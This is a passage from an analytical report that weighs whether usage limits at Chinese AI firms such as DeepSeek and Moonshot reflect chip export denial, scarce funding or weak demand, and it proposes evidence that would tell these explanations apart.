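The shortage did not affect every company equally. On 20 July, the day after Moonshot announced its pause, Tencent extended free use of its Hy3 model on its programming and office agents until 5 August. A company badly short of chips would be unlikely to give agent use away, although Tencent may have thought the new customers were worth the cost. Tencent and ByteDance also have large businesses outside AI that can pay for chips, so the difference between them and Moonshot could reflect money as well as access to chips.

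### What would distinguish chip denial from the alternatives

The explanations predict different things about prices, customers and the effect of new chips.

| Observation | Chips are unavailable | Money is scarce | Demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a connected group of chips in China, compared with abroad | Higher | Similar | Lower |
| Limits on long reasoning and long context, compared with chat | Tighter | Tighter | No limits |
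| Customers who would pay the full cost of their chip time | Turned away or charged far more | Served | Served |
| New investment without new chips | Limits stay | Limits ease | No effect |
| New chips without new investment | Limits ease | Limits stay, unless the chips are cheap | No effect |

Chip rents would be the most direct evidence, because they would show whether buyers in China are competing for chips they cannot get elsewhere. Miller's 2024 remark about rents is two years old and does not distinguish connected groups of chips from isolated ones. The rise in Hopper rents in 2026 does not settle the question either, because a comparison would need rents for the same chip and contract length in both countries.

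If companies limit long reasoning more than chat, weak demand is an unlikely explanation, but they could be short of either chips or money, since a long answer uses more of both. There is moderate evidence that they do. Two of DeepSeek's three November limits affect long context, and Moonshot gave its programming customers a separate plan. ChinaZ's *DeepSeek崩了上热搜 页面显示“服务器繁忙”* (2025) reports an older example from an outage in November 2025, when users complained that DeepSeek let them use its deep-thinking mode only once in four hours. DeepSeek gave no reason, and chat was failing as well.

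In April DeepSeek tied V4-Pro's price to the arrival of Huawei's chips, a prediction that can be tested. So far the record does not support a simple link. The price fell in May, before the date DeepSeek had given for large shipments, and rose again in August, after it. By November the company was limiting free users. Huawei's shipments may have come late, or demand may have grown faster than the supply of chips. The May cut may itself have contributed, if cheaper tokens raised use by more than DeepSeek's servers could handle. More evidence will come when DeepSeek opens the one-gigawatt data centre it plans in Inner Mongolia, part of which could be running by late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek is also considering renting more capacity in the meantime. If it can do so easily, that would suggest that chips are available in China to those who can pay.

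Changes in US policy offer a better test, because they alter the supply of chips on known dates for reasons unrelated to any one company's sales. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August 2026. If their coding services became faster or allowed more use over the following months while those of companies without H200s did not, the chips would be the likely reason. The November rule on rented computing should have the opposite effect, forcing companies that relied on data centres in Malaysia or Singapore to tighten their limits, but not those with chips at home. DeepSeek's November limits cannot count towards this test, because users saw them a day before BIS issued the rule.

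If Beijing let in the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong and usage limits then eased, that would show that Chinese companies had been short of chips. It would not settle who was responsible for the shortage, because the immediate barrier to those chips would have been China's own import policy.
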